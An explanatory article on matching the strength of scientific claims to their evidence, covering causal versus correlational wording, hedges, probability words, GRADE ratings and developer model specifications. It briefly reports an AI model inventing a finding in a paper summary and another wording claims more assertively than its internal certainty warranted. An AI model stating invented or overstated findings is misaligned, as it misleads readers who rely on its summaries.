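# Matching the Strength of an AI's Claims to the Strength of Its Evidence

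## What it means for wording to match evidence

Claim strength is how much a sentence commits its speaker to. "Coffee prevents kidney disease" commits the speaker to much more than "coffee is associated with less kidney disease", and a reader deciding what to drink will treat the two differently. Wording matches the evidence when it is as strong as the evidence justifies, a limit called the allowed strength. Stronger wording is overstatement, and weaker wording is understatement. Researchers who study science communication have for years compared the strength of claims in papers with the strength of claims in their press coverage. The same comparison now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them to summarise studies and answer medical questions.

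### One study in five sentences

Suppose researchers recruit 20,000 adults aged 45 to 70 in one region, none of whom has kidney disease. They ask how much coffee each person drinks and follow everyone for ten years. Of the 8,000 who drink three or more cups a day, 240 develop the disease, or 3 per cent. Of the 12,000 who drink less, 480 do, or 4 per cent. The study is invented, and so are these five ways of reporting it:

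1. "Drinking three or more cups of coffee a day was associated with lower rates of kidney disease in this sample."
2. "Drinking three or more cups of coffee a day may have lowered the risk of kidney disease in this sample."
3. "Drinking three or more cups of coffee a day lowered the risk of kidney disease in this sample."
4. "Coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease."
5. "Drink coffee to prevent kidney disease."

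The sentence with "was associated with" restates the counts, so its author can be quite certain of it. Changing that phrase to "may have lowered" moves the claim from association to causation. "Was associated with" and "lowered" are both linking words, the verb or phrase that joins two things in a finding, but "lowered" means that the coffee caused the reduction. "May" is a hedge, a word that weakens commitment. It makes the new sentence sound modest, but the sentence still goes beyond what the counts show.

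Removing "may have" makes the claim more certain and changes nothing else. "Coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease" then widens the scope by dropping the region, the age range, the three cups and the ten years. It now covers a 25-year-old on another continent who drinks one espresso a week. "Drink coffee" turns the finding into advice, which requires more than evidence that coffee lowers the risk. It also implies that the benefit outweighs lost sleep and any other drawbacks, and these researchers recorded none of those. Even if coffee caused the whole one-percentage-point difference, a hundred people would have to drink three cups a day for ten years to prevent one case of the disease.

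A report can change a claim along several of these dimensions at once, strengthening it on some and weakening it on others. For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired 800 findings from papers with reports of the same findings in news articles and tweets. In one pair, the paper described a correlation between unhealthy weight control among adolescents and fathers' conversations about weight and dieting. The report referred to parents and kids, and suggested that talking about weight "could" lead to eating disorders. It broadened the scope and implied causation but expressed less certainty, so the change is hard to place on a single scale from weak to strong.

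Across the 800 pairs, the report and the paper differed, in either direction, in the type of relation they claimed in 54 per cent and in their level of certainty in 60 per cent. The report was more general than the paper in 49 per cent. Much less often, the report claimed causation where the paper had claimed only a correlation or said there was no relation. This happened in 14.2 per cent of the news pairs and 12.4 per cent of the tweets. The report was more certain than the paper in about a third of both. The raters had degrees in the relevant or a neighbouring field but often disagreed about causality (their agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of the recorded changes probably reflect the raters more than the texts.

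Wührl and colleagues rated causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. The coffee example has advice instead of the last of these. A sentence can be sensational without claiming anything extra. "Wonderful news for coffee lovers" is exciting but commits the writer to almost nothing, whereas "adults should drink three cups a day" makes a substantial claim in a calm tone.

### Why the cohort does not support "lowered"

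The coffee study is observational, meaning the researchers recorded what people were already doing. Heavy coffee drinkers differ from other people in many ways, and any of these differences might explain why fewer of them fell ill. This problem, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, is called confounding.

High blood pressure could explain the study's numbers even if coffee has no effect on kidney disease. Suppose doctors tell patients with high blood pressure to cut down on coffee. Suppose also that high blood pressure damages the kidneys, so that 6 per cent of people who have it develop the disease, against 2 per cent of everyone else, however much coffee they drink. If 2,000 of the 8,000 heavy coffee drinkers have high blood pressure, 120 of them develop the disease, as do 120 of the other 6,000, for a total of 240. If 6,000 of the 12,000 other people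 have high blood pressure, 360 of them develop the disease, as do 120 of the remaining 6,000, for a total of 480. Both totals match the study's.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses the operator do(a) to distinguish carrying out an action from merely observing it. In the invented cohort, the probability of disease given heavy coffee drinking, P(disease | coffee), is 3 per cent, and given less coffee it is 4 per cent. But P(disease | do(coffee)), the rate if everyone in the cohort had to drink three cups, is 3.6 per cent, and the rate is the same if nobody is allowed to. "Was associated with" describes the first pair of numbers, while "lowered" refers to the second pair, which the study never measured.

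A careful observational study compares people who are similar in every recorded factor, such as blood pressure, but factors that nobody recorded can still differ between coffee drinkers and everyone else. A randomised trial deals with both kinds of factor by choosing at random who drinks coffee. The choice doesn't depend on blood pressure, income or anything else, so the two groups are alike on average, and a difference too large for chance to explain is evidence that coffee caused it.

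A good trial would therefore justify saying that coffee "lowered" the risk for the kind of people who took part and the amount they drank. It would not by itself justify "coffee lowers the risk" for everyone, or the advice. Li states the general principle that passing a test does not settle how strong a claim may be. Li's notation lists a claim's strength separately from its boundary, the population or setting where it is supposed to hold. Li also proposes that a well-calibrated report should name the stronger claim that the evidence does not support alongside the one it does. For the coffee study that might read: "Heavy coffee drinkers in this cohort developed kidney disease less often; the study does not show that coffee protected them." Li's paper is a conceptual framework and tests no system, so it is an open question whether readers would benefit from the second half of that sentence.

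### Truth, confidence and evidence

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations, that show the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both change how firmly a model words its claims, which raises the question of what that firmness should depend on.

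One possible standard is factual calibration, which means that expressed confidence agrees with how often the claims turn out true, or P(true | stated confidence p) = p. If a model attaches "80 per cent sure" to a hundred claims, about eighty of them should be right. Calibration is a property of a collection of claims, and a model can achieve it in an unhelpful way. If 70 per cent of its answers are correct and it labels every one "70 per cent sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the reader still cannot tell the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Blanket hedging, which is hedging every claim alike in words, has the same defect.

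Wording can also track the model's own confidence. Researchers usually estimate this intrinsic confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, so nineteen matching answers out of twenty would count as 95 per cent. Wording is faithfully calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches that number, whether or not the claim is true. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, call the model's confidence internal certainty and the confidence its wording expresses linguistic assertiveness, and observe that users normally see only the wording. In their experiments on political statements with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the explanations sounded assertive even where internal certainty was low, and the two measures were only weakly related.

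Evidence match is agreement between claim strength and the evidence grade, which rates how well a claim is supported on an ordered scale such as high, moderate, low and very low. It does not depend on how sure the model is or on whether the claim turns out to be right.

A sentence can match its evidence and still be false. Imagine that two large, careful trials find that a drug prevents strokes, and a model writes "the drug prevents strokes in patients like those in the trials". Years later, bigger trials show that it does not. The model's sentence was false, but it was the right one to write given the evidence at the time. Better trials have overturned many well-established medical practices in roughly this way. A true sentence can also overstate its evidence. Coffee may really protect the kidneys, which would make "coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease" true, but a writer whose only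 evidence is the invented cohort study has still overstated the case and is right only by luck.

A model's confidence can just as easily fail to match the evidence. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat a claim about a herbal remedy, all based on one study of thirty people. A model trained on those pages may give the same answer twenty times out of twenty, even though the repetition added no evidence. "The remedy cures insomnia" would then accurately express the model's confidence but claim far more than a study of thirty people can support. Conversely, a model may have low confidence in a result that excellent trials have established, because the result rarely appears in its training text. A hedge that accurately expressed that low confidence would understate the evidence.

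Research papers do not always keep these targets separate. Ghafouri and colleagues first describe miscalibration as assertive wording that fails to reflect the model's internal certainty, then define calibration as aligning expressed confidence with "actual reliability or correctness". The two definitions agree only when a model's internal certainty is a good guide to its accuracy. The difference matters in practice for training, since the earliest work on training models in linguistic calibration dealt with confidence in answers and did not include grades of evidence.

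There is a reasonable case for preferring the truth as a target, since people want true beliefs, and a model that was right 90 per cent of the time when it said "90 per cent" would serve them well whatever its sources. But someone has to know the answers in order to check. That is easy for trivia questions, but nobody may know for decades whether coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease, while the evidence can be inspected today. Confidence also covers only part of claim strength. Even if readers know there is a 60 per cent chance that coffee lowers the risk, a writer cannot use that number to decide whether the study warrants a causal verb, a sentence about all adults or a recommendation. An evidence grade has its own drawback, because somebody must assign it and competent people can disagree about what it should be.

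### What developers ask of their models

Some AI developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, including how they should express uncertainty. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version of the company's document in 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" among the desired behaviours. OpenAI meant the Spec to guide, among others, people who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgements supply the scores used in training, so the instruction could influence which answers scored highly.

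OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives one reason for models to express uncertainty, which is to limit the harm from "execution errors", such as a wrong dose of medication. It treats this as one safeguard alongside avoiding the errors and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. On this account, a hedge protects the reader in case the model is wrong, which is closest to the concern of factual calibration.

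OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as guidance built on five values, meant to help models use judgement where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. One of these values is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, which rules out overstating a claim to please them.

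How much this standard requires depends on what "knows" means. If it means only that the model is confident, then the model that is sure about the herbal remedy complies while misleading its reader. If knowing something requires good grounds for it, as most philosophers would say, the standard comes close to requiring evidence match. Another of the five values, care, includes following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on. Epidemiologists' reluctance to write "prevents" about a single cohort study plausibly reflects such a norm.

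Examples could settle questions such as whether to write "was associated with" or "may have lowered", a hard choice because both phrases sound careful. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the spec's new examples have answers that several considerations already dictate, so readers learn little from them about hard cases.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. The company replaced it with a new version in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as an account of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants and the reasons for them, and says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Applied to the wording of claims, the Spec's approach tells a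 model to hedge under certain conditions, while the constitution's approach tries to produce a model that cares about not misleading anyone. The constitution's approach could work for sentences that no rule anticipated, but it gives an outside tester less to check against.

Neither company says that its models fully meet its standard. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, found that significant gaps remained. OpenAI has since built a test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* as a measure of how well models follow the Spec, whose defaults cover honesty and factuality. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report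 in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write model specifications.

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude answered that the paper "proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%", but the study was qualitative, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. This is invention rather than overstatement, since there was no weaker finding to inflate, and a single case cannot show how often such errors happen. But Illingworth noticed the error only as an author of the paper, and any other reader would have had little to go by except the summary's tone, which was as confident as an abstract's.

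## Ranking claim words by strength

Checking whether a claim is stronger than its evidence requires a way to measure the claim's strength. Most attempts rank individual words. "Causes" ranks above "is associated with", and a hedge such as "may" weakens a claim. But a hedge doesn't reliably show how much doubt a scientist has, because scientists also hedge for other reasons.

### What a hedge does in a scientific paper

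The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in 1973 for words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. He was interested in categories with blurred edges. Someone who says a whale is, loosely speaking, a fish may know exactly what a whale is, and uses "loosely speaking" to show how well the word "fish" fits.

In his 1998 book on hedging in research articles, the applied linguist Ken Hyland found that scientists hedge to be precise, to protect themselves and to leave readers room to disagree. In a paper on the invented coffee study, "roughly three cups a day" would be precise because people reported their intake from memory. "These data suggest" attributes the claim to the data, which makes a later refutation less embarrassing for the authors. Authors who write "We would suggest that coffee protects the kidneys" may have no doubt about it and just be polite to colleagues who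 have argued the opposite for years. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which motive the authors had.

*SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from machine-learning papers, compares abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges from Hyland's list, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed at about 9.3. That fits the suspicion that writing with a model's help makes papers less cautious. But the list also includes "indicate", which often introduces a firm result, and a count cannot show whether the missing hedges expressed doubt or politeness. A model summarising the coffee paper may remove only a courtesy if it drops "we would suggest", but it changes the claim if it drops "may" from "may lower the risk".

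### A scale with four levels

Bei Yu and collaborators rank sentences by what they literally claim, regardless of motive. *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) describes four levels, shown here with sentences about the coffee study.

| Level | Typical words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | increase, make, lead to, effective in, contribute to; "can" with a causal verb | Coffee lowers the risk of kidney disease. |
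| Conditional causal | may, might, appear to, probably | Coffee may lower the risk of kidney disease. |
| Correlational | associated with, predictor, linked with | Coffee is associated with a lower risk of kidney disease. |
| None | no claim of either kind | Future studies should record how people brew their coffee. |

The scale simplifies the seven-level one that Petroc Sumner and colleagues used in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They gave "linked to" its own level because they considered it ambiguous, and they ranked "can increase" below "increases". Yu's group counts "linked" as correlational and "can" as causal.

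*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) numbers the same four levels from 0 to 3 so a program can check whether a news report ranks above the paper it describes. The numbers show only the order of the levels, not how far apart they are, since the step from 1 to 2 adds causation and the step from 2 to 3 adds certainty. Scope and advice don't affect the score, so "coffee lowered the risk in this sample" and "coffee lowers everyone's risk" both score 3.

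To apply the scale to many papers, Wang and Yu trained a small language model on 3,061 labelled sentences and ran it on the abstracts of observational studies. Of 81,132 conclusions, 31.0 per cent contained at least one causal claim. That total excludes about 23,000 conclusions that made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. Including them would lower the share to about 24 per cent. An enlarged version of the study, *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* (Wang and Yu, 2026), found causal claims in 31.7 per cent of 91,933 conclusions.

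Wang and Yu did not assess how good each study's evidence was, and some observational designs may justify a causal verb, so these figures are not rates of overstatement. They did find that, with journal, topic and study design held constant, teams in Italy had nearly twice the odds of making a causal claim as teams in the United States. Italian teams might have had better evidence, but local writing habits seem more likely to explain much of the gap.

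For both counts, Wang and Yu merged the conditional causal level into the correlational one, reasoning that general readers struggle to tell them apart. This treats "may have lowered" and "was associated with" as equally strong claims. A test with readers could show whether they would notice the difference.

### How people hear the words

Even experts disagree about how strong single words are. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 articles, none of them randomised trials, from 18 prominent medical, public health and epidemiology journals. The 48 reviewers had graduate training in epidemiology, statistics, medicine and related fields. For each article, two reviewers independently picked out the sentence linking the exposure to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied causation, and a third made the final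 decision. The final ratings for the abstracts were none for 13.8 per cent, weak for 34.2 per cent, moderate for 33.2 per cent and strong for 18.7 per cent.

A form of "associate" was the main linking word in 45.7 per cent of the abstracts, while "cause" was the main one in only nine abstracts. The reviewers still found a moderate or strong causal claim in half of the abstracts, so a simple check for forbidden words would have missed many of these claims and made the journals look very careful.

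Haber and colleagues also asked 47 reviewers to rate the linking words on their own. The average order was sensible, with "cause", "prevent" and "affect" near the top and "associate" and "correlate" near the bottom, but the reviewers came close to agreeing only on "cause". For "associate", 26 of the 47 thought the word implied at least some causation. It seemed stronger in context, where 78.6 per cent of the sentences containing it were rated as implying at least some causation. The meaning of some words also depends on the grammar, as with "lower" in "coffee drinkers had lower rates" and "coffee lowered the rates".

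The reviewers had an hour of instruction, practice articles and a shared discussion channel, but the two independent ratings of a sentence matched only 35.1 per cent of the time and were one level apart another 41.2 per cent of the time. A ranking of words can therefore describe a large body of text reasonably well but be unreliable for any one sentence, which is a problem for scoring a model's individual answers.

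Haber and colleagues suggest that the rule against causal language has blurred the meaning of "association". Authors who want to know whether something causes a disease, but are not allowed to say so, write "associated with", and readers learn to read it as a causal claim. Reports of randomised trials also used "associate" more than any other linking word, even though they could often justify a causal verb. Haber and colleagues would rather have authors state the causal question they are trying to answer than have editors restrict which verbs they use. That is a fair objection to judging a paper by its verbs alone, although the team did not check which of the claims were justified.

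Members of the public seem to distinguish fewer levels than the scales contain. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused the other. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) gives the scores from one experiment with 71 participants. Headlines in which breastfeeding "makes" children behave better scored 75 or more out of 100 for causality. "Is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored around 50, regardless of the topic or how much science participants had studied. "Can make" fell between the two groups. Participants treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them level with or below plain correlation.

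Adams and colleagues concluded that readers distinguish three categories: direct cause, "can" cause and everything weaker. The four-level scale instead groups "can" with "makes", which readers distinguish, and separates "may" from "associated with", which readers hardly distinguish. The choice of categories affects how much exaggeration researchers find. Fradera reports that when the team re-analysed the 2014 press data using the readers' categories, only about a fifth of the articles still counted as exaggerated.

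*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to score the main claim in each section of a paper from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Such scores can capture both hedges and boosters, which are words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. But only the two ends of the scale have a description, and if trained reviewers cannot agree on four described levels, the difference between a 6 and a 7 probably means little.

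The distinctions can also disappear when people have an opinion about the subject. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an experiment at Arizona State University on claims linking the painkiller Tylenol to autism. The researchers expected most agreement with a statement of "a mere link", less with "increases risk" and least with "causes". Participants agreed with all three at similar rates, except that those with a college degree were less likely to accept "causes". Adams and colleagues had asked people to judge the wording of a headline, whereas the Arizona participants said whether they agreed with a claim, and many may have been reporting their general view of Tylenol regardless of the verb.

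### When it is reasonable to infer a cause

People often infer causation from "associated with". *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) tested this inference with nonsense words, so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. When people were told that "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and had to choose which caused the other, 77 per cent chose Pneuben as the cause. With "is associated with an increased risk of", the direction reversed, and 87 per cent chose the first thing named. Forcing a choice exaggerates the effect. When people could answer that a third factor explained both, just over half did so for plain "associated with", but 47 per cent still named a cause.

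Lassiter and Franke (2024), in *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language*, argue that this can be good reasoning about why somebody mentioned a correlation. Their example is a notice on lift doors at the University of Edinburgh, with advice to take the stairs followed by the claim that active adults have greater cognitive function. The advice raises the question "why should I?", and a reader takes the claim as the answer. The claim is a reason to take the stairs only if activity improves the mind, not if people with sharper minds simply exercise more, so the reader concludes that the writer meant that activity improves the mind. Linguists call the question that a sentence answers its question under discussion, or QUD.

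Lassiter and Franke tested whether the inference affects decisions by asking about 400 people to advise space colonists who depended on a plant called xeliherb and could also grow one called ralocrop. Some read that a high xeliherb yield was associated with the presence of ralocrop. Others read the same report with a warning that there was no evidence of causation. People who saw no warning were more likely to recommend growing both plants, though the difference was clear only in the version of the story that mentioned a cost of growing ralocrop. The report without the warning led about as many people to recommend both plants as one saying that yields were high whenever colonists cultivated ralocrop. However, around fifty people read each report, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

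Experiments have given less support to the details of the theory. Lassiter and Franke supposed that people reading "A is associated with B" treat A as the topic and ask what caused it, which would explain why they pick B as the cause. Making B the topic, with "Speaking of B, A is associated with it", should then have reversed the preference, but 68 per cent still chose B, the same share as before. Goodwin and Hawkins, in *Lexical Preferences, Causal Inference, and QUDs*, propose that each linking word has its own pattern of use that readers have learned. In their experiments the size of the preference varied between linking words, although none reversed it. The content of the sentence also matters. When Lassiter and Franke called one of the two things a drug, nearly nine in ten people chose it as the cause wherever it stood in the sentence.

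The argument about the notice does not depend on how people choose a direction, but it justifies only a conclusion about what the writer meant. Someone who reads "coffee is associated with less kidney disease, so consider a third cup" may correctly infer that the writer believes coffee has an effect, even if it has none.

The strength of a sentence depends on the sentences around it. About a third of the abstracts that Haber and colleagues reviewed recommended some action, and in 44.5 per cent of those the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the linking sentence did. A program that scored only the linking words would classify many of these abstracts as correlational. Anyone grading a model's answer has to read the advice together with the finding.

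Careful verbs still have some effect. Calvin Isch and colleagues asked American graduates to summarise the findings in real social science abstracts. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 71.3 per cent of those who read the original causal wording wrote a causal summary, against 49.6 per cent of those who read a version in strictly associational language. An even more neutral phrase might lower the second figure further. In a preliminary study for *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, 44 people rated "co-occurs with" as causally neutral and "is associated with" as weakly causal.

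### Putting numbers on "likely"

Words such as "probably" and "likely" express only a degree of certainty, so it should be possible to place them on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, came to want such a scale after a 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35, but colleagues who had agreed to the phrase had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent. In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed fixed meanings, including 93 per cent, give or take about 6, for "almost certain" and 75 per cent, give or take about 12, for "probable".

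The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also assigns probability ranges to words in its reports. "Virtually certain" means 99 to 100 per cent, "very likely" 90 to 100, "likely" 66 to 100 and "about as likely as not" 33 to 66. The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Kent's "probable" stops at 87 per cent and would exclude it. Fixed ranges work for readers who have the right table. They specify only how probable a claim is, so "it is very likely that coffee is associated with less kidney disease" expresses great confidence, but only in a correlation. The IPCC rates the quality of the underlying evidence on a separate scale.

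Language models don't follow such a table unless given one, and they hedge in whole phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Earlier researchers had prompted another model to convert these hedges into numbers, and had checked the results against a survey covering only 18 expressions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a much wider range. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence, sampled 10,000 of these, and paid five online workers per answer to score how confident it sounded from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model, called a mapper, to predict the human score from the text.

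The mapper's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 13.5 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a score. The mapper also takes very little compute to run, so it is practical for scoring the wording of thousands of answers, for example during training.

Screening the ratings probably makes the mapper look better than it is. Tao and colleagues identified workers who reliably followed the instructions, calculated those workers' average score for each confidence level, and threw out every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. If ratings follow a bell curve, this rule keeps about two-thirds of them. Here it kept 12,762 of 50,000, about a quarter. Some of the discarded ratings must have come from inattentive workers, but others may have come from people who honestly heard the phrase differently. The test used only the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings,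 so it measured how well the mapper predicts a consensus that the screening helped create.

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) preserves disagreement about what a phrase means by representing the phrase as a probability distribution, a curve showing how much weight people give to each value from 0 to 100 per cent. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), a hump centred on 50 per cent, while "exactly equal probability" would be a narrow spike at the same point. The curves for medical phrases come from a survey of 142 radiologists. Of these, 17.6 per cent placed "possibly" between 10 and 25 per cent, and almost as many placed it between 25 and 75 per cent.

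Assigning a single number to a claim word hides how differently readers interpret it. Suppose a model examines chest X-rays and writes "likely pneumonia", and ten doctors say what probability "likely" conveys to them. They answer 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent. The average is 75, so a mapper would assign "likely" that number. If each doctor prescribes antibiotics when the probability is at least 70 per cent, the average implies that all ten will prescribe them, but three will not. All ten presumably would have if the model had written "a 75 per cent chance of pneumonia".

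The average can also hide miscalibration. Suppose the model writes "likely pneumonia" about a hundred patients and 75 of them have it. If "likely" is fixed at 75 per cent, the calibration error is |0.75 − 0.75| = 0. Wang and colleagues would instead compute the average of |0.75 − S|, where S is the probability that a reader takes from the word. For the ten doctors, the gaps are 20, 15, 10, 5, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, which average 10. The doctor who takes "likely" to mean 95 per cent expects twenty more cases than there are. For a model that uses only this word, ten points is also the lowest possible error, whatever share of the patients turn out to be ill, so the measure penalises vague wording as well as bad judgement.

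We can't tell from a distribution whether each doctor takes "likely" to cover a wide range or has a precise number in mind that differs from other doctors' numbers. A model may also use the word for a different range than people understand it to mean.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,662 pairs of reports, each covering an X-ray and a CT scan taken within twelve hours of each other. The CT scan served as the answer key because it shows more detail. Radiologists were generally underconfident when they wrote "possibly" and overconfident when they wrote "likely". The method corrects this by suggesting different phrases. For oedema, a build-up of fluid, it advised radiologists to write "may" instead of "present" or "likely". Wang and colleagues warn against applying such advice mechanically, because changing every "present" to "maybe" would make the reports much less informative.

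## Deciding how strong a claim the evidence allows

Deciding whether a claim is too strong requires first judging the evidence for it. In medicine, the most widely used system for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). People who review studies or write treatment guidelines use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and each rating comes with standard wording.

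### How GRADE works

GRADE users rate all the studies of one outcome together, so the same drug can have high-certainty evidence about strokes and low-certainty evidence about quality of life. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a guide to the system's essentials, starts the rating at high for randomised trials and at low for observational studies, because confounding can remain in observational studies after adjustment.

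Five problems can then lower the rating, usually by one or two levels each:

- **Risk of bias:** the studies had flaws, such as many participants dropping out.
- **Imprecision:** there were too few participants or cases to pin down the effect.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
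- **Publication bias:** studies with disappointing results probably never appeared. A set of small, industry-funded studies should raise this suspicion.

Well-conducted observational studies can also move up if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

The steps are explicit, but they still require judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that treated a study as high risk after a single serious flaw, another that required two and a third that required three. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable, but admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias.

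The final rating determines the wording. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* lists the statements adopted by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives a typical phrase for each level.

| Certainty | What the raters believe | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate. | "reduces" |
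| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate. | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different. | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different. | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Separate words describe the size of the effect, as in "probably reduces slightly" or "results in a large reduction".

### Grading the coffee study

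The invented coffee study is observational, so its evidence starts with a GRADE rating of low. Heavy coffee drinkers had 0.75 times the risk of kidney disease that other people had, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.87. The interval is narrow enough not to lower the rating. The effect is too small to raise it, since GRADE users normally look for a risk that at least halves or doubles. The raw counts are not adjusted for blood pressure, which creates a serious risk of bias, so the rating falls to very low. The wording for that rating is "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of coffee on kidney disease."

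If the researchers had adjusted for blood pressure and other known causes of kidney disease and still found the difference, the rating would stay at "low" and the sentence would be "Drinking three or more cups of coffee a day may slightly reduce the risk of kidney disease."

Now suppose a trial assigns 2,000 people to drink three cups a day and 2,000 to drink less, and 60 people in the first group and 80 in the second develop the disease. The percentages are the same as in the cohort, but the interval runs from 0.54 to 1.04, so the trial can't rule out that coffee has no effect. Its evidence starts at high certainty and drops one level for imprecision, which gives "probably slightly reduces". A stricter rater might drop it two levels and write "may". Either way, the trial justifies at least as strong a claim as the much larger adjusted cohort, because the cohort's narrow interval accounts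 only for chance, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce confounding.

A study with no comparison group can occasionally provide high-certainty evidence. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, in which 0.85 per thousand went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Almost nobody suffers a perforation in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the researchers knew that a control group would have had almost none. A model that rated all observational evidence as low-certainty would understate the strength of this finding.

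Recommendations also require a judgement about what patients value. According to Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), GRADE users generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. "Drink coffee to prevent kidney disease" would therefore be too strong a recommendation even with the evidence from the adjusted cohort.

GRADE also works for claims aimed at the public. *Nutrimedia*, a website that evaluates nutrition claims, turns high, moderate and low certainty into "true", "probably true" and "possibly true", or the corresponding versions of "false". These labels are easy to understand, but they seem to describe whether the claim is true when they actually rate the current evidence, and later studies can change that rating.

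### The dispute over causal words

"May reduce" is still a causal claim, and some leading medical journals have not accepted causal wording for observational studies. *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, 2024) quotes the instructions of *JAMA*, which reserved words such as "effect" and "efficacy" for randomised trials. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has a similar rule, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025).

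The journals have good reason to be cautious. A causal conclusion from an observational study relies on assumptions that the data alone can almost never confirm, such as that no unmeasured factor explains the result. A rule based on randomisation is also easy to apply. In AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*, an editor describes constantly having to remove cause-and-effect wording from observational papers.

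The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán objected in 2018 that words such as "association" had become euphemisms for causal effects. He wanted researchers to talk about causal effects openly and say exactly what they meant, which is roughly what an ideal randomised trial would have found. On this view, researchers who analyse a cohort are trying to imitate a trial that nobody ran. The coffee researchers adjust for blood pressure because they want to know how coffee affects kidney disease, and they would have no reason to do so if they only wanted to know whether coffee drinkers had less of it.

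Avoiding causal words can also protect a paper from criticism. If the authors claim only an association, a critic who points out confounding has not contradicted them, because the association exists whatever explains it. Dahabreh and *JAMA*'s editor in chief, Bibbins-Domingo, make this argument and propose replacing the blanket rule with six questions. Authors would state the causal question, the quantity that would answer it, the study design and the assumptions, then explain how the data could answer the question and whether a causal interpretation is tenable. Randomisation would support causal wording, but would not automatically justify it in a trial that lost many participants.

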